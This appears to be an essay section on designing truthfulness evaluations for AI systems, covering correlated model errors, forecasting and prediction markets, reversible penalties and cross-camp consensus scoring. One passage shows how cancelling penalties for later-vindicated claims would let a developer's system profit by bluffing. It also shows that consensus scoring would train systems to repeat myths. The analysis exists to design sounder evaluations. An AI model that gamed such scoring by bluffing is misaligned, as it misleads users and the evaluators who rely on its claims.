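Better models may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer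 on 98.4% of questions, but voting did not always select it.

The same applies to panels of AI evaluators. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and calculated that the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for averaging equally correlated measurements gives the same result, 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21). By that formula, adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the figure above 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

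Consensus can still be useful when models make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among different models was the best practical way to choose among 12 candidate answers to reasoning problems. On one benchmark it chose correctly 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for self-consistency. The paper attributes this to the models making different mistakes, which evaluators can check only on questions with known answers.

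### Waiting for events

Evaluators can turn part of a dispute into forecasts and score them once the outcome is known. They need a precise question, a date and an agreed source of data, and they must record the system's probability in advance. For example, they could ask whether teenage employment will grow more slowly over the next year in a state that raises its minimum wage than in a neighbouring state that doesn't.

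A single forecast of this kind provides little evidence about the underlying dispute. Suppose an economist who expects job losses puts the chance of slower growth at 60%, and one who expects none puts it at 50%. If growth is slower in six of ten independent comparisons, the odds in favour of the first economist's view rise by a factor of only 1.2, compared with about 7.5 if it is slower in sixty of a hundred. Real comparisons would be less informative, because neighbouring states share an economy and a state may raise its minimum wage when business is already good.

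A faster option is to ask the system what a study will find before its results are public. Evaluators can score the answer when the study is published, but the score measures how well the system predicts the study, which could be flawed.

The questions must also be about events that happen after a model's training data ends, since the model may otherwise have read the answer. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) examines whether models score better on forecasting questions when their training data extends past the event. It also describes an earlier experiment in which the median forecast of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, but with only 31 questions, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference.

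Until an event is decided, evaluators could compare a system's forecast with the price in a prediction market. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if the event happens, so a price of 62 cents suggests a probability of about 62%. A system that says 90% would receive a provisional penalty of (0.90 − 0.62)², or about 0.08, which evaluators would replace with its actual Brier loss once the outcome is known. *Truthful AI* suggests that evaluators could keep submitting relevant questions to a subsidised market and re-examine old verdicts when prices change.

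However, markets need someone to declare the outcome. A contract on whether minimum wages reduce employment could pay out only if a panel ruled on the question, and its price would then be a forecast of the panel's ruling. Traders may also rely on the AI systems they are helping to judge. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises the concern that many forecasters now privately consult the same AI source. If traders mostly ask one chatbot, their prices are a poor check on that chatbot.

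Some disputes will never be resolved this way. Nobody can observe what employment would have been if a particular state had not raised its minimum wage. The evidence that would explain the Bronze Age collapse may no longer exist, and the records that could settle the origin of Covid-19 may never become public. People are also unlikely to find out how common life is throughout the observable universe, which *Truthful AI* mentions as a hard question.

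### Reversing penalties

Evans and colleagues recommend marking many verdicts as provisional and continually reviewing them, even if no system has repeated the claim. Otherwise, one mistaken verdict could permanently deter systems from saying something true. They add that if a penalised claim later turns out to be true, evaluators could cancel the penalty where feasible.

Cancelling the penalty for every unjustified claim that later proves true would reward lucky guesses. Suppose a company gains the equivalent of 0.6 points whenever its system makes a flat claim, and evaluators deduct 1 point for each claim that the evidence doesn't justify. The company loses 0.4 points on each unjustified claim. If the system guesses on yes-or-no questions and later evidence vindicates half its claims, cancelling the penalties for that half reduces the average deduction to 0.5 points. The company then gains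 an average of 0.1 points per claim by having its system bluff.

Evaluators can treat the verdict on a claim separately from the penalty for making it. Once a claim is shown to be true, systems should be free to make it. But evaluators should reverse a past penalty only if they misjudged the evidence available when the system made the claim. They can do this without waiting for proof that the claim is true. Facebook, for example, was wrong to treat the claim that the coronavirus was man-made as debunked, even though nobody has shown that the claim is true.

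A fine imposed by mistake is easy to refund, but a mistaken training penalty has already changed the model. To undo it, the developer would have to retrain the model, and might not be able to tell which behaviors came from the mistaken verdict.

### Panels with opposed views

Evaluators who disagree about whether minimum wages cause job losses can publish separate scores. Suppose one panel puts the chance of no job losses at 30% and another puts it at 80%. Each panel scores two statements by the squared distance between the probability each statement gives and the panel's own estimate.

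| Statement | Panel at 30% | Panel at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably no jobs lost" (75%) | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| "No jobs lost" (99%) | 0.48 | 0.04 |

The panels disagree about how bad each statement is, but both prefer the cautious one. A developer could safely train on that shared preference. Penalizing each statement by only the lower of its two scores would have much the same result as the band penalty.

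Separate scores also show readers how much depends on the choice of panel. But readers may look only at the panel they already agree with, and companies will advertise whichever score makes them look best. Each score also depends on who is on the panel. Jordanova (2026), in a study connected with a fact-checking platform, asked five leading models to rate real claims from the platform's users on a five-point scale from true to false. The models failed to reach consensus on 63% of 997 claims, and on 23% the highest and lowest ratings were at least two categories apart. Evaluators could treat such disagreement as a sign that a question needs closer examination, but models can also disagree because some are wrong about a settled fact.

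Another approach is to give credit only to statements that people from opposing camps accept. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, uses this principle to choose which user-written corrections to display under posts. Its algorithm uses past ratings to estimate which users tend to disagree, and favours notes that users on both sides find helpful. A large group therefore cannot get a note displayed just by outvoting a smaller one.

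On minimum wages, this approach would favour the kind of answer that the caveat rule allows. Both camps might accept that economists disagree and that large increases are riskier than small ones, while each would reject the other's unqualified claim. On other questions, agreement between camps can be a bad guide to truth. The acceptance rates below are invented.

| Statement | Camp A | Camp B | Lower rate |
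|---|---|---|---|
| Economists disagree about how many jobs minimum wages cost | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| Humans caused most of the recent warming | 95% | 40% | 40% |
| The climate has always changed | 85% | 95% | 85% |
| People use only 10% of their brains | 65% | 65% | 65% |

If a statement needs 60% acceptance in both camps to pass, the false claim about brains passes and the true claim about warming fails. The statement that the climate has always changed scores highest, although it is true only in a sense that doesn't explain recent warming. A system trained on these scores would learn to repeat popular myths and avoid facts that one camp dislikes. Evaluators could exclude warming and brains from this scoring, but they would first have to decide that those questions are settled.
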